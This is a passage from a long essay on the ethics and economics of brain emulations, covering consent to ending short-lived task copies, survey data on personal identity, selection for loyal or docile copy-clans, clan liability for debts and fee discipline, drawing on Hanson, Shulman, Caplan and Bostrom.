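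David Lewis's paper *Survival and Identity* (1976) offers a way between them. Lewis treats a person as a series of momentary stages, and two people can share stages as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. On that account, four people were sitting in Judith's chair at one minute to nine, thinking the same thoughts, and one of them had two hours left. She did sign, because all four did, but she is a different person from the one who carries on, and she stops existing at eleven. The agreement then resembles a lottery that four people enter together, knowing that at least one of them will lose. We generally allow people to take such risks, but whether we hold the loser to the bargain once she knows who she is depends on the bargain. Soldiers may not resign on the morning of an attack, but a volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw at any point, whatever she signed, and her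 signature mostly serves to show that she understood what she was joining.

Parfit discussed a similar problem in his story of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her to. When he begs her in middle age, she may reasonably feel that she made the promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her. A firm that ends a protesting copy could make the same argument about the Judith of nine o'clock. The parallel is weak in two respects. The nobleman changed over decades, while the copy has had two hours and has learned one new thing, which of the four she is. He also stands to lose only some land, while the copy would be ended.

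Judith can also misjudge the arrangement, because the person who renews consent each morning is always the one who carried on. Suppose a firm makes a thousand copies of her every morning for a year, as in Slate Star Codex's scheme, in which the continuing worker spends every day on holiday. Each morning, 1,001 people wake up remembering the night before. A thousand of them work that day and are then ended, while the other has a holiday and is the only one left the next day. After a year she remembers the holidays but none of the copies' last hours at work. To make an informed decision, she would need candid reports from copies shortly before they were ended, and perhaps from copies the firm had released from the agreement and no longer had any power over.

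Some people would consent even if they didn't believe the forgetting view. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who is ready to die for her country. He suggests she might be ready to do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept replacement by an emulation who will do more good. Consent on these grounds is more robust, because the person giving it has already accepted the possibility that it is a death. But much depends on what the copy is working for, since it is easier to imagine someone dying to save their country than to fulfil a commercial lease.

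### What people say when asked

The 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers included a related question, whether a traveller survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of the 931 respondents, 36% or 38% (tabulations differ) accepted or leaned towards "survival" and 31% towards "death". The rest were undecided or rejected the choice. Respondents with a psychological account of personal identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those with a biological account favoured death by 70% to 12%. Those who think identity is a further fact, over and above the physical and mental ones, leaned towards death by 47% to 33%.

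In 2020 the survey went to a larger and broader group, and on teletransportation 40% chose death and 35% chose survival. The two groups of respondents differed, so the change does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation; 54% chose death and 27% chose survival.

Shulman notes that the teletransporter question concerns a person's "descendants" and leaves out "copy-siblings", people copied from a common ancestor. The traveller steps out with all her memories up to the moment of scanning, and nobody else has a claim to be her. Judith's copy has no descendant, and the sibling who carries on knows nothing of the last two hours. Someone who answers "survival" may still think that the copy dies, for instance because he holds Nozick's view. Someone who answers "death" has already denied that matching psychology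 is enough for survival, so he has little reason to think that the copy survives in the original. The share answering "survival" is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on support for the forgetting view than as a measure of it. The limit is rough because a follower of Parfit might well refuse to answer a question about identity.

Experiments with non-philosophers deal more directly with copying. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri gave participants stories in which one person seems to end up in two places at once. Participants consistently judged that the same person was in both, which most theories of identity rule out. If ordinary people think this way, they may find it natural to say that Judith is still alive after one of her copies stops. Children seem less sure that a mind can be copied at all. In *Do children think that duplicating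 the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children expected the second hamster to share more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. Neither study tested what people think is lost when one of the two stops.

Hanson has some informal evidence of how people react to ending a copy. He told Fitch that many people become indignant when he describes a copy who lasts a short time and is then erased, but that much of the objection disappears when he says the copy will retire to a slower speed. On Hanson's own figures, that retirement may give the copy less than one more day of experience, so people seem to object to the stopping and to care much less about how much life follows. Hanson thinks they then become too relaxed, because emulations would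 resent slow speeds as a loss of status, and slow retirees would be like ghosts, out of touch and mostly ignored. However, a reader commenting on Caplan's review imagined switching on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching him off again, and guessed that Hanson would call this murder but that most people wouldn't.

### Copies who refuse

Hanson doesn't expect copies to resist being ended, and Reason's reviewer thinks this is a mistake. Each copy would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity, which seems to the reviewer a huge potential source of conflict. He concedes that rebels wouldn't get far, since a copy would have only the energy and computing time her task required. But copies might still want to revolt. Their compliance wouldn't show that they accepted being ended, because a copy who objected strongly but had only a few minutes of computing time left would probably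 behave much like one who didn't mind.

Caplan expects little resistance, for a different reason. He thinks the emulations who get copied would be the most docile people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also asks why their creators wouldn't simply use threats. Employers today don't motivate staff with pain because the staff would leave, and the regimes that did use it, such as Stalin's, could punish leaving with death. Leaving wouldn't protect a task copy either, because she would only be ended sooner, unless some law or contract gave her somewhere to go.

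Karnofsky's reluctant copy got her way by bargaining, and a firm could make that a standing right by letting any copy choose retirement when her task is done. On the earlier figures, retiring a fast copy costs about as much as her hour of work, so if one copy in twenty chose it, the right would add about 27 cents to the cost of each job. The added cost is this low only because the figures assume an economy that doubles every month. At present growth rates, retiring one copy in twenty would add $47.50 to a $5.50 job. A firm could then afford to offer the choice only if almost no copies took it, and would be tempted to present retirement in a way that discouraged them.

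A copy can also refuse for psychological reasons, and Hanson is less confident about these than his comparison with the party suggests. He told Fitch that he has really struggled with how emulations will feel about copies of themselves, because the relationship is not much like any that people have now. We readily treat yesterday's self and tomorrow's as one person, but selves spread across space may feel more like competitors. If so, the copy at one minute to eleven will see the original as another lawyer who gets to stay.

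### How to treat a mind that lasts two hours

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an early technical roadmap for brain emulation, proposed that we assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. He was thinking largely of emulated animals, which can't tell us what they experience. Under this rule, we would treat Judith's copy with the same concern for pain, fear and humiliation as Judith herself. The rule doesn't settle whether stopping the copy is killing her, since the original Judith never faced that situation.

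In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent would reliably protect minds in an economy of copies, even minds as capable as a human adult. They point out that if the market wanted compliance, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass. Individual consent works tolerably well among humans partly because one accommodating person cannot fill a whole profession. An accommodating emulation could do so by copying itself, and would then undercut other emulations on the terms for ending copies as well as on wages.

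The party comparison is also less convincing when a template makes many copies. A template who sends out a thousand two-hour copies a day generates 730,000 hours a year of experience that nobody will remember, or about 83 years. A comparable party guest would forget 83 years for every year he remembered, and most people would think something had gone wrong in his life, however pleasant the parties were. Parfit's argument doesn't obviously fail at this scale, since each copy still loses only two hours. But anyone who gives it a one in ten chance of being wrong has to multiply that chance by 365,000 endings a year.

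One precaution would be to save each copy's final state before stopping her. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that developers of advanced AI systems keep enough information to reconstruct them, so that somebody could later revive them and give them better lives. A copy whose final state is saved has in effect only paused. This does her little good if nobody ever restarts her, but if stopping her was a mistake, it can be reversed for as long as the file lasts. The precaution would not be possible for the copies in Hanson's sealed safe, because their final states contain the secret that the safe exists to protect.

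## How selection would favour minds loyal to their copy-clan

Most emulations might come to believe that ending a task copy isn't a death, whether or not it is, because, as Slate Star Codex describes it, anyone who refuses to use such copies falls behind economically. Hanson made an evolutionary argument of this kind in 1994, and Shulman extended it from minds that tolerate their own ending to minds that would sacrifice themselves for their whole group. The argument requires that minds differ in how they regard copies and death, that copies keep their template's attitudes, and that some attitudes attract more money for copying than others.

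### What varies, what copies inherit and who pays

People differ in their attitudes to copies and death. Shulman cites the 2009 survey of philosophers on teletransportation as a sign that many would take a broad view of their own survival. People also differ in their willingness to live in poverty, and Hanson thought few of those who would make productive emulations would accept subsistence pay.

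Some selection happens before anyone makes a copy. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will. The volunteers would include many who believe that the emulation will be them, and others who have little to lose. In 1994 Hanson suggested that many might be cryonics patients, frozen at death in the hope of later revival. The founders of the clans would probably be more relaxed than the public about being replaced by a copy.

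Emulations differ from ordinary families most in how they inherit traits. Hanson's example of human selection for large families is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all those children lived and stayed, the group would grow four and a half times in each generation, but it loses the children who leave the faith. A copy starts with all of her template's convictions, along with everything else in the template's head, because copying is asexual and never shuffles traits between minds. If the best contract lawyer happens to be devoted to her copies, or to hate jazz, most contract lawyers will soon share that attitude. An attitude could therefore become common among emulations even if it never made anyone money.

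The people who pay for copies decide which minds multiply. Hanson expected lenders to seek "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. Lenders can look ahead, so he thought they would change the population's values faster than blind selection could. Employers would pay for copies of the best worker in each field, and clans would reinvest what their members earn. Shulman adds that when wages barely cover hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and emulations who live on wages can no longer afford to run.

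In Hanson's account, emulations who are reluctant to copy themselves end up with a small share of the wealth. Those who copy themselves wildly because they like company become numerous for a time, but then they fall behind too. In the long run, selection favours whatever brings a lineage the highest return on its money, which it may spend on training or rest as well as on copies.

Selection would also favour a particular attitude to risk. Hanson's comparison with the forgotten party was about a copy made for a risky venture. If such a venture fails nine times in ten and otherwise returns twenty times the stake, a clan that stakes ten copies on ten independent ventures doubles its money on average, but has a 35% chance of losing every stake. With a hundred independent ventures, that chance almost vanishes. But copies who think alike may well all back the same bad idea, and a clan that repeatedly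 stakes everything on one venture will eventually lose everything. Hanson concluded that selection would favour near indifference to risk over the long term, which in practice means caution about how much of its wealth the clan risks in any one period.

### What a 5% advantage does

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these quantities. Suppose a clan makes up 1% of all emulations, and that each time the economy doubles, the number of other emulations also doubles while the clan multiplies by 2.1, or 5% more. The ratio of clan members to other emulations starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 at each doubling, so after *n* doublings it is 1.05^*n* / 99. After 100 doublings the ratio is about 131.5 / 99, or 1.33, which makes the clan 57% of the population. The table gives the clan's share for other advantages and shorter periods.

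| Extra growth per doubling | After 12 doublings | After 24 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 57% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Hanson forecasts monthly doublings for a year or two, which fits the left two columns better than the right-hand one that supporters of the argument tend to picture. Those 12 to 24 doublings are enough to take the clan from 1% to about 3%. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate, and at double today's rate 100 doublings would take 750 years. Small advantages therefore matter little unless the era lasts far longer than Hanson expects, but advantages of 20% or more could greatly change the makeup of the population within the year or two he forecasts.

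The model assumes that the clan pays for its own growth and that its productivity advantage never changes. Shulman's bidding argument drops the first assumption, which makes selection much faster. If only one clan can pay the going rent for a computer, its rivals lose their machines as soon as their leases run out, however small the gap in productivity. The second assumption probably makes the model overestimate the speed of selection. A clan of contract lawyers will run out of contracts, and further copies will then push down its own fees. Rivals can also imitate a training method or find another person with the same talent.

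The model also leaves out bad luck, which could be severe because the clan's members share their weaknesses. Hanson suggested that an emulation might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Every long-lived copy of one person might reach that limit at roughly the same age. The model leaves out laws against copying as well, and the reason the clan grows faster. The 5% might come from loyalty or from being very good at contracts.

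### Motives that lead to the same behaviour

Shulman defines a superorganism by its members' readiness to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, whatever their motives. He thinks a view of survival like Parfit's, a soldier's devotion, or a concern only for results would each produce this readiness. He expects the best candidates for copying to have some mixture of these views, along with skill at the job.

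Judith's task copy would hand in her memo at eleven and stop whichever of the three motives she had. The motives would lead to different choices if something unexpected happened. Suppose a stranger offers at ten to smuggle her out and run her for free in exchange for the client's file. The copy who expects to survive as Judith has little need of the offer, and accepting it would harm a woman whose future she regards as her own. The soldier refuses if accepting would harm whatever she serves, but that may be her country rather than the other Judiths. The copy who cares about results asks what the stranger wants the file for. She would also consent to the replacement of Judith's entire clan by a better one, and a clan would have little reason to cultivate that trait. Selection for clan wealth would favour her only while she believed that enriching the clan was the best way to do good.

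Shulman also describes how loyalty could arise without any search for loyal people. Suppose A cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two copies, B and C. She cares equally about both, so she does best if each cares about the other as much as about herself, and she would use whatever training could achieve this. She has to act before the split, because afterwards B will care only about B's own future selves. A has no such motive to make B care about the descendants of a sister copy made last year, since they are not A's future selves. The loyalty therefore covers the whole clan if the scanned founder uses such training, but only a later copy's descendants if that copy is the first to use it, say a century later.

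### How far selection pushes

Accepting one's own end, preferring the clan to oneself and being devoted to a group are easy to confuse, because a devoted copy does all three. But selection acts on how much money each brings in, and the amounts differ greatly.

Selection would most clearly favour copies who accept being ended. On the earlier figures, an hour's output costs about $10 from a continuing lawyer and $5.20 from a one-hour task copy, so a clan whose members all refuse to end has to charge nearly double for any short, self-contained job. No clan could survive that handicap in a subsistence economy, except in work that builds from day to day. Accepting an end doesn't require loyalty. A copy might accept because she believes the party comparison, because she promised, or because she has never thought about it much.

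A clan whose members put it before themselves also saves what it would otherwise lose to cheating and spend on preventing it. A self-interested copy might, for example, pad her hours, sell a file or run extra copies of herself on the side. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of this gain cheaply. He notes that for centuries farmers managed under ordinary property rules, even though they faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Emulations have an advantage over farmers because a copy can agree, before she exists, to start with certain resources and to have her life end when she can't pay for more. Hanson grants that there would be some selection for minds who accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to produce loyal devotion to a superorganism.

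An invented example shows why the amount of selection matters. Suppose a firm can choose among a thousand scanned people whose skill at contract law follows a bell curve. One in five would accept short-job terms and stick to them, one in two hundred would die for her copies, and neither trait is related to skill. On average, the best lawyer among all thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of the 200 who accept the terms is at about 2.7, and the best of the five devoted ones is at about 1.2. If each standard deviation is worth 10% of an average lawyer's output, the firm loses about 5% of that output by requiring acceptance and about 21% by requiring devotion. Devotion would have to make up the other 16% by preventing cheating. The loss shrinks slowly as the pool grows, and with a million candidates the firm still loses about 12% by requiring devotion.

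Shulman could answer that a clan needn't start with a devoted mind, because it can strengthen the motive later by trying training methods on thousands of copies. If that worked, devotion would be much easier to obtain. In 1994 Hanson had imagined cruder methods, including the equivalent of drugs and even torture, repeated from identical starting points until something worked. He didn't advocate them, and suspected that ordinary human values vary enough to make them unnecessary.

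The argument that selection would favour devotion is weakest for groups wider than the clan. A clan that gives its earnings to its country, or to humanity, has less to spend on copies, so its share of the population falls unless the group compensates it. A government might do so by copying its most patriotic soldiers. Shulman argues that a country that allows self-sacrificing emulations would outgrow those that ban them, and the others would have to drop their bans or submit. But there are few nations, and the outcome of a contest between them depends on much besides their citizens' motives.

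### Selection inside a clan

The variation considered so far comes from differences between the people originally scanned, and it runs out quickly. Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job, and once a handful of clans have won, little variation remains for selection to act on. From then on, he wrote, values can evolve only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

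Within one clan, all variation comes from drift and deliberate alteration, and selection can work against loyalty. Suppose a clan of a million expects each member to pay a share of her earnings into a common fund, and one member drifts far enough to spend her share on copies of herself instead. If her line doubles relative to the others each time the economy doubles, it matches the rest of the clan in size after 20 doublings, since 2^20 is just over a million. With only a 5% advantage per doubling, it would need about 283. If the economy doubles monthly, as in Hanson's scenario, the faster case takes 20 months and fits within his era. The clan would then lose ground to clans that had kept their discipline, but only after the disloyal line had taken it over.

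Selection for loyalty depends on who can make copies. If the clan makes every copy from one archived template, a copy who becomes disloyal leaves no descendants, so her disloyalty is not passed on. If members can copy themselves, the new copies inherit what those members have learned, but also any change in their loyalties. Shulman's training scheme, in which the best performer becomes the next template, falls between the two. Any change in that performer's loyalties would spread to later copies, so the testers would have to check loyalty as well as skill.

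Hanson gives a reason to expect a lot of drift. He cites the finding that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart. He thinks each member of a family of a million copies would try even harder to be different in some way, including in her values. So as loyalty makes a clan larger, its members have more reason to become unlike one another.

### Whether devotion would dull the mind

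Hanson's other objection in his reply to Shulman is that perfect team loyalty may weaken minds in other ways. Genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into strongly loyal teams, and people seem well adapted to this. Pushing them closer to what he calls a "borg" ideal, after the collective mind in *Star Trek*, would therefore probably reduce other abilities, such as mental agility.

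The reasoning is sound if human loyalty is limited because more of it would make people duller. But it may instead be limited because our ancestors' teams included people who might desert or exploit their teammates, and a completely trusting member would have been easy to rob. The suspicion that was useful there may be largely wasted among copies of oneself, so emulations might become somewhat more loyal without becoming duller.

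In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson responds to the fear that competition would turn emulations into drugged, single-minded workers. He says that breaks reliably raise productivity, and that the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind neglects its task but finds hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who attend only to the task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. This is evidence against narrowing workers' attention, but a devoted copy could still daydream. The greater risk for a loyal clan is too much agreement. Hanson warned in 1994 that a large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which would handicap it in creative trades. Members who would rather end than disappoint the family may also be slow to tell the template that her plan is bad. No experiment has tested this directly. It may not matter for standard leases, but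 a clan doing research could lose more to unspoken objections than to theft.

### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan accepts that selection on emulations would be fierce but expects it to favour docility. Caplan (2016) argues that most humans won't see emulations as human, so the law won't protect them. Humans will at first control which brains get copied and into what circumstances, and self-interest will push them towards slavery. Owners can pre-select docile personalities, then make a few dozen test copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and use the results as a quota for all the others. Since owners will keep breeding emulations for docility, as farmers do with animals, organised rebellion is unlikely. In another post, Caplan (2016) makes the central economic argument that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them.

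A docile worker obeys whoever holds her file, which need not serve her clan. She would accept being ended without fuss, but if told to, she would also inform on her fellow copies or work for less than they had agreed to charge. An owner could see clan loyalty as a defect, since a million copies who put each other first might all stop work at once. If Caplan is right, selection produces the willingness to end that Hanson and Shulman predict but removes the clan loyalty. Hanson himself described something similar in 1994, when he wrote of lenders who wanted "pliable" borrowers. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists a similar possibility, that selection might favour artificial minds who like a slave-like condition.

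In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson searched the economic literature for support for Caplan and reported finding little. Personality researchers class docility with passivity, which goes with agreeableness but most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. Neither studies of hiring nor records of slave-buying emphasise docility much. Prices in the American South rose for youth, artisan skill and a guarantee that the slave was not sick or likely to run away. The guarantee against running away supports Caplan a little, since buyers paid more for submission. Hanson mainly argues that control by pain suited work an overseer can measure, such as picking cotton, while most jobs for emulations would be complex, depend on judgement and be easy to sabotage.

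The speed of emulations makes them harder for a human owner to oversee. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that if the owner checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day, three or four years would pass for the workers between checks. Top managers would do something like millennia of work between inspections. McCluskey expected a firm under such control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. Caplan's test copies would give the owner good information only about jobs that stay much the same for years.

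In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive than workers today. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that employees in rich countries now accept more ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson (2016) also allows that humans with a passion for dominance might force emulations to be extremely docile even if this lowered output.

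He also concedes part of the argument about supply. The first volunteers would be well-paid people at the peak of their careers who didn't expect to become slaves, but if even one productive emulation is enslaved, and the law allows it, her copies could fill an entire slave sector, however careful the other volunteers were. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reproduces an exchange in which Caplan says that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated and that no standard academic theory covers this. He is right that the theory is missing, and who owns the copies probably matters as much as who gets scanned. Outside owners who fund the copying have reason to pick docile minds. A clan that owns its hardware and pays for its own copies would rather have members who are docile with clients and loyal to the clan. A two-hour copy drafting a lease will rarely have to choose between obedience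 and loyalty, but the copy who manages the clan's savings will, and a clan that had selected its members only for obedience would be foolish to give one of them that job.

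## How a copy-clan would handle money, blame and rivalry

A clan that owns its hardware and pays for its own copies has to hold savings, raise money, sign contracts and accept legal liability for members who break them. Hanson expects clans to do all this as units, and also to bargain over wages, buy goods and act in politics together, because he thinks emulations would trust their clan more than people now trust their families, or even an identical twin. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each with a single name, such as "John", that everybody recognises. These clans would know one another very well and discriminate against rarer ones.

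How a copy-clan would handle money, blame and rivalry depends mostly on reputation. A client who has worked with one copy of Judith knows a good deal about the next, which is why Hanson suggested in 1994 that large numbers of standardised workers might have a special advantage in trades like contract law. If one copy is careless, the others lose work, so they have a reason to care what she does even if they feel nothing for her.

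### Paying for one copy's default

Suppose Judith's clan has 10,000 working members, and each owes $20,000 for her hardware. Every year 200 of them stop paying on purpose. The lenders lose $4 million, and because they can't tell in advance who will default, they recover it by charging every member an extra $400 a year. In 1994 Hanson suggested that lenders could either refuse a whole copy family once one member had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole.

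The threat of refusal alone would not stop a selfish copy, who gains $20,000 and loses only her own access to credit. But the other copies, who did nothing wrong, would lose theirs too. They would rather pay her debt, so the clan sets up an insurance fund to which everyone contributes. The fund alone makes nobody better off, since covering 200 defaults costs each member the same $400 that the lenders used to charge. Members gain only if the clan is better than a bank at preventing defaults. If it can cut them from 200 a year to 20, the contribution falls to $40, and the clan can spend up to $360 a member on policing and still break even. A clan probably would be better at it, because its members know what tempts a Judith and can refuse to make further copies of one who cheats.

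In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson extended the idea from debts to offences in general. He thought that holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does would be workable, though perhaps not the best rule, and that if the punishment were a fine, families could insure against it. But a member with full cover has little reason to watch the others, so whoever runs the fund has to do it, a drawback Hanson does not discuss.

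Task copies make some form of clan liability hard to avoid. If a copy of Judith made at nine sells the client's file at ten and ends at eleven, the client has nobody to sue and no assets to seize. The client will therefore want a promise from someone who will still be there, most obviously the clan. Hanson points out that archived copies can help a court establish what somebody knew and intended. An examiner could run Judith's saved state from nine o'clock and find out whether she was already planning the theft. If she was, the original planned it too. If the copy had the idea at half past nine, the original owes the client money but has done nothing wrong.

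Evidence from human borrowers only weakly supports the claim that joint liability improves repayment. Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan's *Group versus Individual Liability* (2014) describes a trial at a Philippine bank that lent to groups of poor borrowers who had to cover one another's debts. The bank removed this obligation from half of its lending centres, chosen at random, and three years later defaults had not risen. The borrowers still met and repaid in front of their neighbours, which may have kept them repaying. A clan might likewise get most of the benefit from its reputation, without formal liability.

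Older human clans were routinely held responsible for what their members did. *Rule of the Clan* (Peter 2014), a blog review of a book by the legal historian Mark Weiner, credits him with a coherent theory of why societies without effective courts and police have to hold kin groups accountable. In that theory, feuds and honour killings are part of how such societies settle disputes, and suppressing them is unsafe until something like modern law exists. *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), a working paper comparing China and Europe over the last thousand years, adds that moral commitment within a group makes agreements easier to enforce. Hanson's scenario has working courts, so a clan might owe only money for its members' wrongs. If courts failed, a clan whose credit depended on every member might discipline them brutally, and outsiders would have little reason to interfere.

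### Keeping the fee up

Competition between copies pushes wages down to running costs, which leaves nothing to repay the cost of training a specialist. Hanson argued in 1994 that some families would solve this by centralising the decision about how many copies to make, so that no copy could create others on her own. He thought informal pressure might be enough in other families.

Suppose only Judith's clan knows a certain kind of shipping law. Clients will pay $55 an hour if the clan offers 50,000 hours a week, and the fee falls by $1 for every extra 1,000 hours. Each member works 50 hours a week, and her hardware costs $5 an hour (ignoring rest and briefing).

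| Members working | Fee per hour | Weekly surplus per member | Weekly surplus for the clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $55 | $2,500 | $2.5 million |
| 1,200 | $45 | $2,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1,500 | $30 | $1,250 | $1.9 million |
| 2,000 | $5 | nothing | nothing |

The clan does best with 1,000 members. But a member who secretly makes one extra copy and keeps its earnings collects almost $2,500 a week. The copy's extra hours lower the fee by five cents, which costs each member, including her, $2.50 a week. If every member does the same, the fee drops to $5 and nobody earns anything above costs.

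The clan can prevent this by keeping the only usable saved state in an archive that no single member controls, or by having members who would not want to cheat. Shulman relied on the second, arguing that a group with shared, stable values could refrain from excess copying and keep the profits to pay for further training, without needing the courts. Hanson's centralised family depends less on its members' characters, though the Judiths who control the archive still have to be honest.

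A limit on copying only stops other Judiths from pushing the fee down. If a rival clan can learn the same branch of law for $5 million, the high fee gives it a reason to do so, since two weeks of the surplus in the table's first row would cover the cost. The limit also fails if anyone steals a saved state. Judges may object to it too. Competition law generally lets one company decide how much to produce but forbids separate sellers from agreeing to restrict supply, and no court has had to consider whether 1,000 Judiths are one company or 1,000 sellers.

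The same discipline would help a clan bargain over wages, since it could withdraw its existing copies as well as withhold new ones. A firm whose lawyers were all Judiths could lose them all on the same day, so it would do well to hire from several clans even if Judith were the best lawyer available.

### Advice from other copies' lives

Hanson imagines clans coaching their members through voices in their heads, using statistics on how similar copies have fared. Suppose a copy named Judith is considering a move into litigation. The clan has records of 400 copies who made the move, and a year later 260 of them, or 65%, said they would do it again. The sampling error is about five points either way. These answers come from copies of the same person as Judith, whereas a human lawyer who asked 400 colleagues would learn what lawyers in general think of litigation.

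The figure could still mislead her. The 400 chose to move, perhaps because they were already restless. The clan could remove this bias by starting several hundred copies from one saved state and drawing lots to decide which of them went into litigation. Until the draw, the two groups would be the same person, which no trial on humans can arrange. The essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, which is about genetic clones rather than emulations, similarly describes the members of a clan as a permanent study of one another's preferences. It predicts that clans would guard what they learn like trade secrets, and suggests that in elite clans the secrets may be worth far more than the genes.

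It is less clear how much of this advice people could stand. In *Help Me Imagine*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked readers to picture a tight-knit working community, such as a cleaning company whose staff also marry and play tennis with one another. In the scenario, somebody made a hundred copies of the whole community five years ago, with everyone's permission. Its members might refuse to hear anything about the other copies, or they might want to know how many of the copied couples were still together and what they had fought about. They might even arrange to watch the same films and eat the same dinners as the others, to keep the others' experience relevant. But if they did exactly the same things as an exact copy, they would learn nothing from it.

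Hanson saw that such comparisons would change the relationships. A woman who doesn't mind her husband staying late at a party may become annoyed when she learns that most of her copies were furious about it. If a few copies of the husband run away, every copy of the wife has reason to worry. A quarrel between two people becomes partly a quarrel between their clans. Because couples react to the records, later records describe marriages that earlier ones have already affected.

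### Competing with other copies

In Hanson's 1994 example, a lawyer named Judith is copied. The original keeps her painting, her husband and her job, while the copy starts from scratch, even though she remembers the wedding too. On the morning they split, a client could not choose between them on merit. The copy may accept the arrangement at first and feel differently when the original gets the partnership they both wanted. The largest prize would be to become the template for the next thousand copies, since no one would inherit the losers' experience of the past year.

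In the book, clans try to prevent such contests by keeping their members from arguing or competing. Each social setting includes only one member of a clan, and Hanson thinks that avoiding direct meetings would help clans bond. A clan could also assign posts by lot, which two copies with the same abilities might accept as fair. But he wrote in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly, and he advised anyone hoping to be widely copied to consider whether they get along with people like themselves.

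Clan rivalry would carry over into politics. If every emulation had one vote, a clan could get ten votes for about the price of one by running ten copies at a tenth of normal speed. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Weighting would remove the advantage of running many slow copies, but rich clans would still have an advantage. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

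### Favouritism and the work team

The trust that makes a clan a good borrower can also make it hard for outsiders to work with. In *Beware Extended Family*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gathers research suggesting that strong families are good for their members and bad for everyone else. People with strong family ties report being somewhat happier and healthier, but they trust strangers less and are less willing to move. One study he quotes followed 124 management changes in family-controlled Canadian firms. Share prices fell 3.2% over three days when a relative took over, but did not fall significantly when anyone else did. Other studies he quotes found that firms under the founding family were worth more and ran more efficiently.

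Favouritism also affects who applies for a job. ECGI's *Family Firms and the Employee Talent Gap* describes research in which employees' average IQ rose after an outsider replaced a family chief executive, compared with firms that kept the job in the family. In a randomised survey at the University of Copenhagen, high-achieving students were less interested in working for family firms even when the pay and the job were the same.

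Industrial economies grew rich partly by giving up the cooperation that strong clans offer, because they needed people to change jobs, move and deal fairly with strangers. Hanson applies this to emulations in *Cooperate or Specialize*, on Overcoming Bias. Copies have even stronger reasons than cousins to favour one another, so he expects firms and cities of emulations to watch closely for favouritism and avoid depending on any one clan. A firm might forbid one Judith to hire, promote or audit another. Even an honest Judith would be a poor judge of another's work, since she is likely to find the same arguments convincing and overlook the same mistakes. Hanson thinks this problem would make emulations rely less on professional experts of any kind. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that he understates what large clans have to gain, and that better reputation systems, for instance, need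 not reduce flexibility much.

Teams would also help firms. In Hanson's mass labour markets, an employer copies a whole team that works well together. The members of each copied team start together, socialise mostly with one another, almost never split up, and end or retire together. They come from different clans and think in different ways, but tend to be of similar age. Because emulations don't need to prove that they belong to their clans, Hanson expects most of them to put their personal energy into their jobs, teams and associates.

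Loyalty to the clan could conflict with loyalty to the team. Suppose the clan tells its members to stop work until a firm raises its fees. The Judith on a five-person team has never met most of the Judiths she would be striking for, and her four colleagues would fail without her. She might well refuse. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), concluded from interviews with prisoners that German soldiers kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the small group around them, and much less out of political conviction. The historian Omer Bartov objected in *Hitler's Army* (1991) that casualties on the eastern front destroyed such groups too quickly for that loyalty to be the explanation. A team that starts, works and ends together doesn't have that problem. If Shils and Janowitz were even partly right, the clan would matter most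 when a copy borrows money or signs a contract, and the team would matter more during the working day.

### What studies of twins can tell us

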